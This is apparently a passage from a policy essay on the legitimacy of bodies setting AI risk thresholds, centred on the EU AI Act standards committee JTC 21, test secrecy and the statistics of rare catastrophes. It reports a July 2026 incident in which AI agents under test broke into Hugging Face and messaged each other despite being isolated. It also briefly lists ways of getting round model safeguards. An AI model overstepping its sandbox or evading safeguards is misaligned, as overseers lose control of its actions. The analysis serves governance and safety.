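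Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard only after the Official Journal has cited it. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A charity that thinks a standard is dangerous has to persuade a member state or the Parliament to object. If JTC 21 ever set a threshold for biological risk under these rules, developers could already be relying on it when the first formal objection arrived.

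On this evidence, JTC 21 fails the transparency check, although it publicises its work more than other committees do. It only partly passes the openness check, because comments come late and through intermediaries. It is accountable mainly to the Commission.

### The shortcuts of October 2025

JTC 21 also did badly on efficacy, missing its August 2025 deadline. CEN and CENELEC responded by relaxing their procedure. Normally a draft goes through a public enquiry, a formal vote of the national members, and then ratification. In October 2025 the two organisations' technical boards decided that an AI standard could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry result, without the formal vote. They also asked for the small drafting group that was to finish six of the most delayed texts.

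Their reason was the delay. The AI Act's main duties on high-risk systems were then due to apply from August 2026, and companies would have had no standards to follow. That would have hurt small companies most, since a provider without a cited standard has to devise and defend its own method. The formal vote can also look repetitive, because national bodies already vote on the draft during the enquiry.

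But the text may change between the two votes. Suppose a draft requires developers to restrict access to a model that doubles novices' success rate. The draft passes the enquiry, some companies comment that "double" is too strict, and the drafters change it to "triple". In the usual procedure, national bodies could still reject the new version in the formal vote. Without that vote, the standard could be published with a threshold that no country had voted for.

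Skipping the vote also saves relatively little time. The vote usually takes about two months, plus the time needed to prepare the final text. Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) puts the average time for developing a European standard at around six years, so most of the delay must come from other stages.

The effect of a small drafting group is harder to judge. Few members of JTC 21 wrote much before October 2025, so the group may partly have formalised an existing arrangement. In an ordinary working group, though, a trade union's expert can read each version and object while the wording can still easily change. If a small group hands over a complete text and a deadline, the same expert can object only by causing further delay. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a joint paper by the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, had already called for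 a system in which groups like theirs "are not only present but can have an impact". A small drafting group makes it harder for them to have that impact unless it reserves places for them.

CEN and CENELEC could have saved nearly as much time with less harm to inclusiveness by skipping the formal vote only when the drafters made no substantive changes after the enquiry. Otherwise, they could have held a short vote on the changed clauses.

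A body that sets AI risk thresholds will sometimes have to act within days, for instance if testers discover that a model can do something unexpected. It makes sense to let a small group tighten a threshold immediately, provided the change lapses after perhaps six months unless the full committee approves it. Loosening a threshold can wait for the full committee.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. In July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so their drafting must follow the principles of the rule of law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the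 minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It also wanted a better balance of interests, and proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and put thirteen questions to the Commission in her opening letter (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they worked. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, under which the Commission must carry out "detailed monitoring" of their work.

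The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it had a duty of detailed monitoring and described its own role as central, a clear change of emphasis from the year before. But it maintained that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose structure and procedures are internal matters, and it rejected the campaigners' main demands.

The Commission's first explanation was that it did not hold the documents. It had no record of the experts' employers, and CEN and CENELEC kept the agendas and minutes on their own platform. Yet several Commission officials can log in to JTC 21's folders on that platform. If reading a document there does not count as holding it, a private body can keep its papers beyond the reach of freedom-of-information law even while officials regularly consult them.

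The Commission also argued that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, which EU law on access to documents protects unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This is plausible for drafts, because the national standards bodies sell the finished texts and some customers might settle for a free draft. It is much less plausible for agendas and membership lists, which can't replace a standard. As for the composition of groups, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing it would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model.

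The Commission's objection that the expert-group rules would shut out AI companies applies only to the ban on conflicts of interest. Publishing the names of members' employers would exclude nobody. Besides, the Commission's 2016 decision on expert groups requires independence only of people appointed in a personal capacity. Companies can join a group as organisations if they are on the EU's public register of lobbyists. JTC 21 could similarly let company staff take part as declared representatives of their employers.

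In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter dated 30 April, Anjinho acknowledged that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitored the work and what it had done to make the process inclusive, but transparency remained unresolved. The Commission had inferred from a 2024 judgment on finished standards that no overriding public interest could justify disclosing drafts and minutes. Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss how the Commission would handle requests for such documents and whether it had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies.

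On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman announced that Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent. Her request concerns the organisations that write the standards, which suggests that she did not accept their private status as a reason for the Commission to leave their procedures alone.

The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply. By Schmidt's definition, accountability requires someone who can impose consequences as well as ask questions, but Anjinho's main sanction is public criticism. Her inquiry still made the process more transparent, because the Commission had to explain in public how many officials follow JTC 21, what they do there and why it would not release the minutes.

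According to Eversheds Sutherland, the new Standardisation Regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026 is meant to increase transparency and make certain standards cited in EU laws freely accessible. Free access would help the people who have to follow the standards, but it would not open the drafting process to outsiders.

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) also describes a plan to let companies use interim results to show conformity. The plan could undermine the Commission's case for keeping drafts secret, which is that they have no legal effects. That defence would no longer cover an unfinished text if a company could use it to help prove compliance.

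### Standards bodies that work in the open

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical rules for the internet, shows that a standards body can draft in public. It publishes its drafts and keeps public archives of its mailing lists. Anyone can join a discussion without paying for membership, and participants who think a group has treated their views unfairly can appeal, first to its chairs and then to higher bodies. Most active participants are still engineers whose employers pay for their time, so open procedures have not produced a balanced mix of participants.

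ETSI has the same official status in the EU as CEN and CENELEC. Companies join it directly, and it has traditionally given larger ones more votes. This was an input problem, which the EU addressed in 2022 by amending its law so that only national standards bodies take the main decisions on harmonised standards at ETSI. The amendment did not relieve civil society groups' usual shortage of time and staff. Yet ETSI publishes its finished standards for free, and it has put early drafts for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, on a public website. A body can therefore be relatively open about its drafts even if its voting rules have favoured large companies.

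Neither the IETF nor ETSI depends on selling standards, so openness costs them less than it would cost the members of CEN and CENELEC. If the EU wants those members to publish drafts, it may have to replace some of their income. That would be a small price for a threshold on catastrophic risk, and a new body could avoid the problem by never selling its rules.

### When good procedure passes for democracy

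The political scientist Jens Steffek, in *The limits of proceduralism* (2019), objects that people can mistake good procedure for democracy. Suppose the hypothetical committee of thirty members, twenty-four of them from AI companies, published its minutes, declared every interest and sent the public health association a careful answer to each objection. It would do well on most of the checks, but the companies would still have twenty-four votes and the association none. The committee could even cite its correspondence with the association as evidence that it had consulted the public, which would make a lax threshold harder to challenge.

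Schmidt concedes much of this, since she regards good procedure as necessary but not sufficient. In the 2013 article, she also argues that people seldom notice a process that works well, but that incompetence, corruption or bias can discredit both the participation that went into a decision and its results. An assessor should apply the same asymmetry to the checks. If a committee hides its members' employers, outsiders have a good reason to distrust its threshold, and publishing them only removes that reason.

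Steffek's objection is strongest when nobody outside the committee can act on what it publishes. Where a parliament can override the threshold, open procedures make the parliament's control more effective. Published minutes might show, for example, that the committee assumed five attempted attacks a year when intelligence agencies had suggested fifty. Members of parliament could then ask why, and change the threshold if the answer was poor.

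Procedure also matters more for catastrophic risk than for most other subjects of standards, because years without a disaster may reflect luck rather than a sound limit. People therefore have to rely more on how the committee reached its decision. They have far more reason for confidence if an independent team repeats the committee's trial and gets the same result than if the committee replies courteously to many comments.

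### Secrecy about dangerous-capability tests

A committee that tests models for biological danger has good reasons to keep some material secret. An account of which advice helped novices could also help an attacker. Requests that got past a model's safeguards will keep working until the developer fixes the weakness. Publishing test questions also lets developers train their models on the answers, and their scores are then a poor measure of what the models can do.

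These reasons apply to only some of the information about a test. If a committee reports that twenty of fifty novices finished a procedure with a model's help and five of fifty without it, a terrorist learns very little, but a statistician can check whether the difference is likely to be chance. The committee also has no safety reason to hide the pass mark, the required level of confidence, how the testers recruited the novices or who paid for the work.

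Test designers can sometimes publish a safer substitute for dangerous questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, contains more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers chose questions about knowledge related to weapons and removed those they considered too hazardous to release. Anyone can inspect the published questions, but answering them is much easier than carrying out an attack, and developers can train models on them, so a committee would probably need a secret test as well.

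In another case, the Commission had refused to release in full a risk assessment by the social media platform X. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that Anjinho criticised the Commission for relying on a general presumption of non-disclosure, which treats a whole category of documents as secret, when it should have examined the report individually. A committee could follow the same principle by giving a reason for each passage it withholds. "Names the strain used in the trial" is a good reason, but "relates to biological security" is too broad because it could cover almost anything.

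Independent inspectors should then examine what the public cannot see. The Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards is a modest precedent, because her staff inspected documents from the Commission and the standards bodies. Her office promised not to share anything the Commission considered confidential without the Commission's agreement, and to delete such material soon after the inquiry ended. For a biological test, the inspectors would also need security clearance and enough scientific knowledge to recognise a badly designed trial.

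Inspectors would need to read enough of the evidence to find mistakes. Suppose a developer claims that its model refused 1,000 dangerous requests, but the model gave useful help with 50 of them. An inspector who reads 60 of the answers, chosen at random, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these failures. If there were only 10 failures, her chance would fall below half. She therefore has to read more answers if the committee wants to catch rarer failures.

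An inspector who arrives after the test may not know whether the testers changed the rules when they saw the results. The testers can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of their plan before the test. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the text. It does not reveal the plan, but even a small change to the plan would produce a different hash. The inspector can later calculate the hash of the plan she receives and compare it with the published hash.

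Secrecy should also end when the reason for it does. A flaw in a safeguard may need to stay secret only for the few weeks a developer takes to repair it, but instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous may have to stay secret indefinitely. The committee could set a review date for each withheld passage and let the inspector, rather than the developer, decide whether the danger has passed.

Neither the developer nor the committee should be able to choose or dismiss the inspector. She should be free to publish her conclusion without their approval, leaving out dangerous details, and to say publicly if they refuse to show her a document.

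## Testing output: whether the threshold protects people

Technical bodies usually defend themselves by pointing to their results. Hardly anyone knows who wrote the standards for lifts or household wiring, but lifts rarely fall and few houses burn down. This is a good output argument for ordinary products because outsiders can check it. Hospitals record burns and fire brigades record fires, so if a new standard for cookers works, the recorded burns and fires should fall within a few years.

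A committee that limits catastrophic risk can't offer that kind of evidence. If its threshold works, no disaster happens, but disasters of that size are so rare that the next few years would probably pass without one even if the threshold were far too lax.

### How much a quiet record proves

Statisticians have a simple rule for events that have not happened yet. Suppose that an event has the same probability *p* in every trial and that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances in another. The probability of seeing no event in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest value of *p* that is still compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

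(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Under the hypothetical risk threshold from earlier sections, no model may add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. A trial here is one model in public use for one year (a model-year). Setting 3/*n* equal to 1/10,000 gives *n* = 30,000 model-years.

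| Model-years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly rate compatible with the record | Time needed with 100 models in use |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 4 months |
| 300 | 1% | 3 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300 years |

Three years without an incident across 100 models would therefore not rule out a rate a hundred times the limit. Even if the true rate were one in 1,000, ten times the limit, the chance of such a record would be 74%, compared with 97% if every model just met the limit.

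A catastrophe would be much more informative, because the chance of one or more in those three years would be at most 3% if every model met the limit. The record can therefore provide strong evidence against a threshold but very little in its favour. Because the threshold limits only the risk that a model adds, even after an attack investigators would have to show that the attacker used a model and would probably have failed without it.

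The figure of 300 model-years is also optimistic, because AI models do not fail independently. All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a trick that gets past the safeguards of one copy will usually work on the others. Models from different companies have often learned from much the same text, and some tricks work on several of them. If the 100 models belonged to five families, each with its own shared flaws, three years of use might provide evidence closer to 15 model-years' worth than 300. The upper bound would then be about 20% instead of 1%.

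An incident in July 2026 shows how closely AI failures can be linked. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The testers had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but the agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, so it would have been badly wrong to treat them as 1,200 independent trials.

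The assumption that the probability stays constant is also wrong. Models become more capable and attackers learn, so a year without incidents in 2024 is weak evidence that a model released in 2026 will be safe.

### Whether the tests measure the danger

An assessor therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. The first question is whether the tests behind the threshold measure what they are meant to measure. Bisconti and Galisai consider current evaluation methods immature. They point out that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching, and that a small change in the data can sharply reduce performance.

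Even a widely used test can be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59% had checks that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had been trained on some of the test's problems.

A model looks more capable than it is if it has seen the test problems in advance, and less capable if the checker rejects correct solutions. In a test for dangerous abilities, the second error is worse. Suppose a developer must restrict any model that can do at least 40 of 100 dangerous tasks. A model can do 50, but the checker wrongly rejects three in ten of its correct solutions. It scores 35, so the developer may release it without restrictions.

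A test can also be accurate but too narrow. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the requirement means little until somebody specifies what has to remain stable and under which disturbances. The same applies to a model's safeguards, which may refuse nearly every dangerous request typed in plain English and still fail when a user spreads the request over twenty messages, writes in another language or pretends to be a vaccine researcher. An assessor should ask which of these the testers tried. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers publish a list of the functions and interactions not yet tested, with a schedule for testing them.

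A trial can show how many novices complete a harmless laboratory procedure with a model's help. However good the trial is, it doesn't verify that this result predicts success in making a real weapon. To confirm that, researchers would have to watch people try to make one.

Independent re-testing guards against luck and dishonesty. If a developer ran a trial five times and reported the most reassuring result, an outside laboratory would probably get a worse one. Bisconti and Galisai propose that laboratories report how much results vary between runs and between types of hardware, and that developers supply a ready-made software environment so that others can repeat a test.

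A laboratory that repeats a badly designed test will also repeat the test's mistakes. If ten laboratories had used the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified, they might have agreed closely on scores that were too low. A result is more convincing if a second team designs its own test of the same ability and reaches a similar conclusion. Designing a new test costs more, and the team still depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

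### Near misses, borrowed limits and triggers for revision

Near misses are more common than catastrophes and so provide more data. In a near miss, a model might give dangerous help to someone who means no harm, or to someone whose next order a laboratory supplier refuses. Suppose one near miss in a hundred turns into a catastrophe. If 300 model-years passed without a near miss, the annual rate per model would probably be below 1% for near misses and below one in 10,000 for catastrophes. Observing 100 models for three years would provide as much evidence as observing one model for 300 years, if the trials were independent.

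The figure of one in a hundred is a problem because nobody can measure it without having seen catastrophes. If the true figure is one in five, the same record is consistent with a rate twenty times higher.

A lack of reported near misses may also mean that nobody looked for them. Bisconti and Galisai say that near misses in AI are often found only when somebody analyses the logs afterwards. They want tamper-proof logs that record each input and output, the version of the model and any outside tools it used. The Hugging Face attack supports their point. By OpenAI's account, it took place between 11 and 13 July, but the company did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The agents were still in testing, so a threshold that applied only when a developer released a model would not have covered the attack.

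Companies will report fewer near misses if each report can lead to a penalty. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA scheme can usually avoid punishment by the aviation regulator. An AI threshold body could offer similar protection, though the number of reports might then rise even as safety improved.

A committee can also compare its threshold with limits in other hazardous industries. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills a thousand should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. The hypothetical threshold of one in 10,000 would then be ten times too lax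 for a single model, and the gap would grow with the number of models in use.

This comparison can reveal a carelessly chosen limit, but it cannot show that models stay within it. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail. They also have roughly 20,000 reactor-years of experience worldwide, including at least five serious meltdowns, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Three of the five happened at Fukushima after the same tsunami, so even these were not all independent events. AI developers have no comparable data, and copying a respected figure from the nuclear industry could make their guesses look calculated.

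Because a threshold may turn out to be wrong, an assessor should also ask what would make the committee revise it. Bisconti and Galisai distinguish between what developers can monitor continuously, what they should test at intervals and which changes call for a full reassessment. They want the rule for deciding this written down in advance. For a biological threshold, the committee might have to reconvene within two weeks if a new way round the safeguards worked on models from two developers, or if novices did twice as well in a trial as the committee had predicted.

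Triggers like these respond only to events that somebody foresaw and is measuring. Full reassessments are expensive, so a developer also has a reason to describe a large update as a small one. An expiry date solves part of this problem. If the threshold lapses after a year unless the committee renews it, and no new model may be released while it is lapsed, the committee has to review the evidence again even when no trigger has gone off.

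Tamponi and colleagues propose a public repository of tests and methods, to which AI providers could contribute, so that standards don't go out of date between revisions. However, companies might end up supplying most of the methods used to judge their own products.

When nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm. This suits a system whose failures start small, such as one that gives poor medical advice. It works less well for a system that could help someone make biological weapons, because the first clear sign of harm could be an epidemic.

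### For whom the output is good

A standard can serve one group well and another badly. Tamponi and colleagues mention software for detecting shoplifters, where a shop may accept false alarms as long as the software finds most of the thieves. In an invented example, 100 of a shop's 10,000 customers steal something, and the software flags 95 of them along with 200 honest people. The owner may be delighted, but about two-thirds of the people the guards stop are innocent, and they would probably judge the software less favorably. If a robustness standard checked only that the software still found 95 thieves in poor light, the software could pass even if it flagged twice as many innocent people.

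Companies and consumers also have different reasons to welcome EN 18286, the quality management standard from JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists benefits mainly for companies: a practical framework, legal certainty and a clearer way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer body ANEC expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

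Both descriptions may be right, but one has stronger evidence than the other. Companies gained a legal advantage as soon as the Official Journal cited the standard. Consumers gain only if better-managed companies make safer systems, and it is too early to have measured whether they do. ANEC also helped write the standard, so it is not an independent judge of the result.

In the 2004 paper, Scharpf bases output arguments on people's interests rather than their stated preferences, so people's mistaken beliefs about a policy do not count for or against it. An assessor therefore cannot determine whether a threshold protects people by asking each group how satisfied it is.

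People's opinions about catastrophic risk can differ widely from their interests. If 100 models each add exactly the risk that the hypothetical threshold allows, the expected number of deaths is 100 × 1/10,000 × 1,000, or ten a year. Among eight billion people, each person's yearly chance of dying this way is about one in 800 million. Hardly anybody will write to a committee about such a small risk, but a company facing a three-month delay will. Most complaints will therefore be that the threshold is too strict, even if it is far too lax.

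The assessor should estimate gains and losses separately for developers, users and bystanders, and include patients' losses from delayed medicines. An average of ten deaths a year is not enough for this, because it could mean that nobody dies in most years and a thousand people die about once a century.

### When a standard arrives late

A threshold protects nobody until it applies. Missed deadlines are a procedural defect, and they counted against JTC 21 under efficacy in the previous section. Under output, an assessor should count only the delay's effects on people.

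The first of 31 planned harmonised standards for the EU AI Act took about 41 months to become applicable. The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. A timeline from the Council of the EU gives April 2025 as the original deadline. The Commission replaced its request in June 2025, and the two organisations shortened their procedure that October. They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

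In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk AI to allow time for the delayed standards to be completed. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in products.

The postponement has a lasting effect too, because the Act will cover systems already in service on those dates only if their design later changes significantly. A company that brings hiring software into service in November 2027 may be able to leave it unchanged for years without taking on the new duties, in which case job applicants would lose more than sixteen months of protection.

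EN 18286 now looks early because it was cited more than a year before the duty it supports applies. But if the legislature postpones a duty until the standard is ready, the committee will never appear late. An assessor should therefore measure delay from the date on which the public was first due to get protection.

JTC 21 is only partly to blame. It began work before the Act was final, and the Council's timeline describes the standards as highly complex and the first of their kind. The Commission could also have written its own rules, which the Act calls common specifications. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gap.

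AI capabilities changed a great deal in those 41 months. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* both put the doubling time of this horizon at about four months. The Institute's figure uses a stricter measure that requires success 80% of the time.

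At that rate, the horizon would double about ten times in 41 months and become roughly a thousand times longer. METR's own measurements suggest a smaller increase, of at least 270 times. Its January 2026 table gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and METR later estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

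Models did not become 270 times more dangerous over the same period. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and someone making a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A model that completes a task half the time may be too unreliable for an attack. If an attack has five stages and the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, it will complete all five about 3% of the time, unless it can notice a failure and try again. The risk also depends on how many people want to attack and how well the safeguards work.

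Danger can also grow without any change in the time horizon. A novice might need only one correct answer to get past the step where earlier attempts failed, and a model can give that answer in seconds. A committee that tied its threshold to the time horizon could completely miss this increase in danger.

Old tests become less informative as AI systems take on longer tasks. A test from 2023 that asks a model questions about biology measures little of what an agent can do by working for hours, searching databases and correcting its own mistakes. If a committee needs 41 months to revise a test, the test's results will probably apply to a kind of model that few people still use. The tests may need revision several times a year, even though the limit on risk could stay the same for decades.

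### Two checks by the European Commission

Haste would also have had drawbacks, because a bad standard, once cited, gives unsafe systems a presumption of conformity. The European Commission has checked for bad standards at least twice. It compared the texts with the law, so it did not have to wait for someone to be harmed.

In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its Joint Research Centre reviewed all of JTC 21's draft harmonised standards. They used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN-CENELEC for its outside consultants. The checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests to be reproducible and able to show objectively that a product complies. Requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that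 makes it.

The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the exercise had shown JTC 21's experts which gaps remained. It did not tell her whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed, or which drafts were affected. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether any of the faults would have endangered people.

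The Commission also examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could support Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. The standard dates from 2023, so adopting it might have given companies something to follow much sooner. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, finding "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk and in what their management systems are for.

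An invented example shows why the definition matters. Software for screening job applications wrongly rejects 1,000 disabled people. Ten of them sue, and each wins €20,000. A company that manages only its own risks will record a loss of €200,000, and the other 990 people will not appear in its accounts. If managing only those risks could earn it a presumption of conformity, the company could follow the standard fully while failing most of the people the Act is meant to protect.

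The Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001, which was already available, because it protected the wrong interests, and Europe waited for EN 18286. That decision is better evidence about output than a count of published standards would be. It does not mean that ISO/IEC 42001 is a poor standard for its own purpose, or that EN 18286 will make anyone safer.

The Commission has weaknesses as a reviewer. It wants the standards soon and has urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays, but it will also decide whether the standards are good enough. It assesses whether a standard offers the level of protection the law requires, but says it has no power to interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements. Where the law sets no figure for acceptable risk, Commission officials can reject a test that nobody could reproduce or a definition that leaves out the public, but they have much less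 basis for rejecting a clear, reproducible test whose pass mark is too lax.

A public authority reviewing a threshold for biological risk would need a numerical limit and its own estimate of the harm the most dangerous permitted model could do. It would also need access to the test data, and staff who could redo the committee's calculation with different assumptions about how many people attempt an attack.

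## Weighing the three results against each other

Applying all three criteria usually gives mixed results. A committee may write excellent tests and answer every objection while giving the people at risk no vote, or it may allocate its seats fairly and write poor tests. Somebody then has to decide whether strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Scholars disagree about this, and their answers can lead to opposite verdicts on the same committee.

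### How far one criterion can replace another

According to Scharpf, input and output arguments support each other within a democratic state, as when elected politicians keep control of the law that governs an independent central bank. He accepts that there are trade-offs but denies that performance on one dimension could "fully substitute" for a deficit on another.

Institutions beyond the nation state have to rely more on output for their legitimacy. Scharpf (2012), in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, argues that the European Central Bank and the EU's Court of Justice depend on output arguments alone. Elected governments take no part in their decisions, and correcting those decisions can require a treaty amendment that every member state must ratify. But such institutions rely more on output only because little else is available, which does not show that output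 is enough.

Schmidt is more willing to let input and output offset each other. She thinks good policy may make up for weak participation, and that a lot of participation may legitimate even an ineffective policy. She makes no such allowance for good procedure, but thinks bad procedure can damage both input and output legitimacy. Her main example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and improper contracts. The scandal obscured what the Commission had achieved, including its work on enlarging the EU, and helped critics who already considered the EU undemocratic.

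Schmidt writes that good output "may be seen" to offset weak input, which is partly a claim about what citizens will put up with. People with secure jobs may not care who sits on a standards committee, but that doesn't give the committee a right to decide how much danger they live with.

The criteria need not compete. In her 2010 working paper, Schmidt argued that raising one kind of legitimacy can strengthen the others, and hoped for a "virtuous circle". For example, the lift manufacturers chose too weak a colour contrast for their buttons. Including people with poor sight on the committee would have improved its input legitimacy, and probably its output legitimacy too, by producing a better standard.

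In *Political legitimacy between democracy and effectiveness* (2014), the political theorist Claudia Sternberg questions the assumption that input and output legitimacy inherently trade off, and argues that the two necessarily go together. She supports this with a study of how the European institutions talked about their own legitimacy from the 1950s to the early 2000s. The study is more direct evidence of which arguments institutions use than of whether those arguments are sound.

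For a risk threshold, though, there is a good reason to agree with her. Nobody can score output without first defining a good result. If a committee that gives the public almost no voice also chose the aims, a high output score may mean only that the committee met its own aims.

Another approach is to list conditions. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose three for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would significantly exceed. Its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and declared goals.

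Buchanan and Keohane treat these as "counting principles", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. The more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. They say it would be "excessive" to treat them as minimum conditions that an institution must meet in full. An institution that breaks its own rules might still be legitimate if it protects basic human rights and the alternatives are worse. However, success in liberalising trade would not excuse an institution that abuses human rights. So they allow an institution's benefits to make up for some failings, depending on how valuable those benefits are and what would happen without the institution.

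They also presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it. A private committee that no government has ever approved would therefore start at a disadvantage, however good its tests.

### Two bodies and four ways to combine the scores

Suppose an assessor scores two bodies from 0 to 1 on each criterion. Body A, run by highly skilled engineers from AI companies, gets 0.2 for input, 0.5 for throughput and 0.9 for output. Body B gets 0.5 on all three.

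| Rule | Body A | Body B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the three scores | 0.53 | 0.50 | A is better |
| Multiply them | 0.09 | 0.125 | B is better |
| Require at least 0.4 on each | Fails on input | Passes | Only B is acceptable |
| Average input and output, with throughput as a ceiling | 0.50 | 0.50 | A tie |

Averaging the scores lets a high score on one criterion fully offset a low score on another, so A's excellent output makes up for its poor input. Multiplying them penalises imbalance, and a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. If each criterion has a floor, high scores elsewhere can't make up for a score below that minimum.

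The last rule is one way to express Schmidt's view numerically. A's input and output average 0.55, but its throughput score limits the result to 0.5. Improving A's procedure to 0.9 would raise the result only to 0.55, because good procedure can't make up for weak input and output. If A's procedure were so corrupt that it scored 0.1, the result would also fall to 0.1.

An assessor who prefers averaging still has to choose the weights. The two bodies have the same throughput score, so only the weights on input and output matter. A is 0.3 behind on input and 0.4 ahead on output, so B wins if input has more than one and a third times the weight of output. Somebody who thinks that consent matters most when lives are at stake could easily give input that much weight.

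A less obvious problem is that the scores have no natural unit. An assessor may be confident that 0.9 is better than 0.5 without being able to say how much better. Suppose a second assessor ranks everything in the same order but is more generous at the lower end, so each of her scores is the square root of the first assessor's. Body A now gets 0.45, 0.71 and 0.95, which average 0.70, and body B gets 0.71 on each. B is now narrowly ahead on the average, although the two assessors' rankings are identical.

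The floor gives the same result after this change. On the second assessor's scale the equivalent of 0.4 is 0.63, and A's input score is still below it. A floor only requires people to judge whether a body is above or below a line, and they can often agree on that even when they can't agree on an exact score.

### Why floors suit irreversible harm

A threshold on catastrophic risk needs floors because the output score is mostly a forecast. Even years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the threshold was strict enough. Under averaging, body A beats body B only if A's output score is above 0.8. If the evidence is compatible with any score from 0.1 to 0.9, A's average could be as low as 0.27. If nobody can tell which body's threshold protects people better, output gives no reason to prefer either body, while B scores higher than A on input and the same on throughput.

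A's own engineers tend to be best placed to estimate its output. If a high estimate can make up for empty public seats, they have a reason to believe that the output is high.

A government also can't wait to see how well the committee performs, as it might with a standard for kettles, because an epidemic could be the first clear evidence that the compensation had failed.

Multiplication does not fully solve this problem. If body A gave the public a few more seats and raised its input score from 0.2 to 0.3, its product would rise to 0.135, above B's 0.125. After that small concession on input, an untested claim about output would again decide the result.

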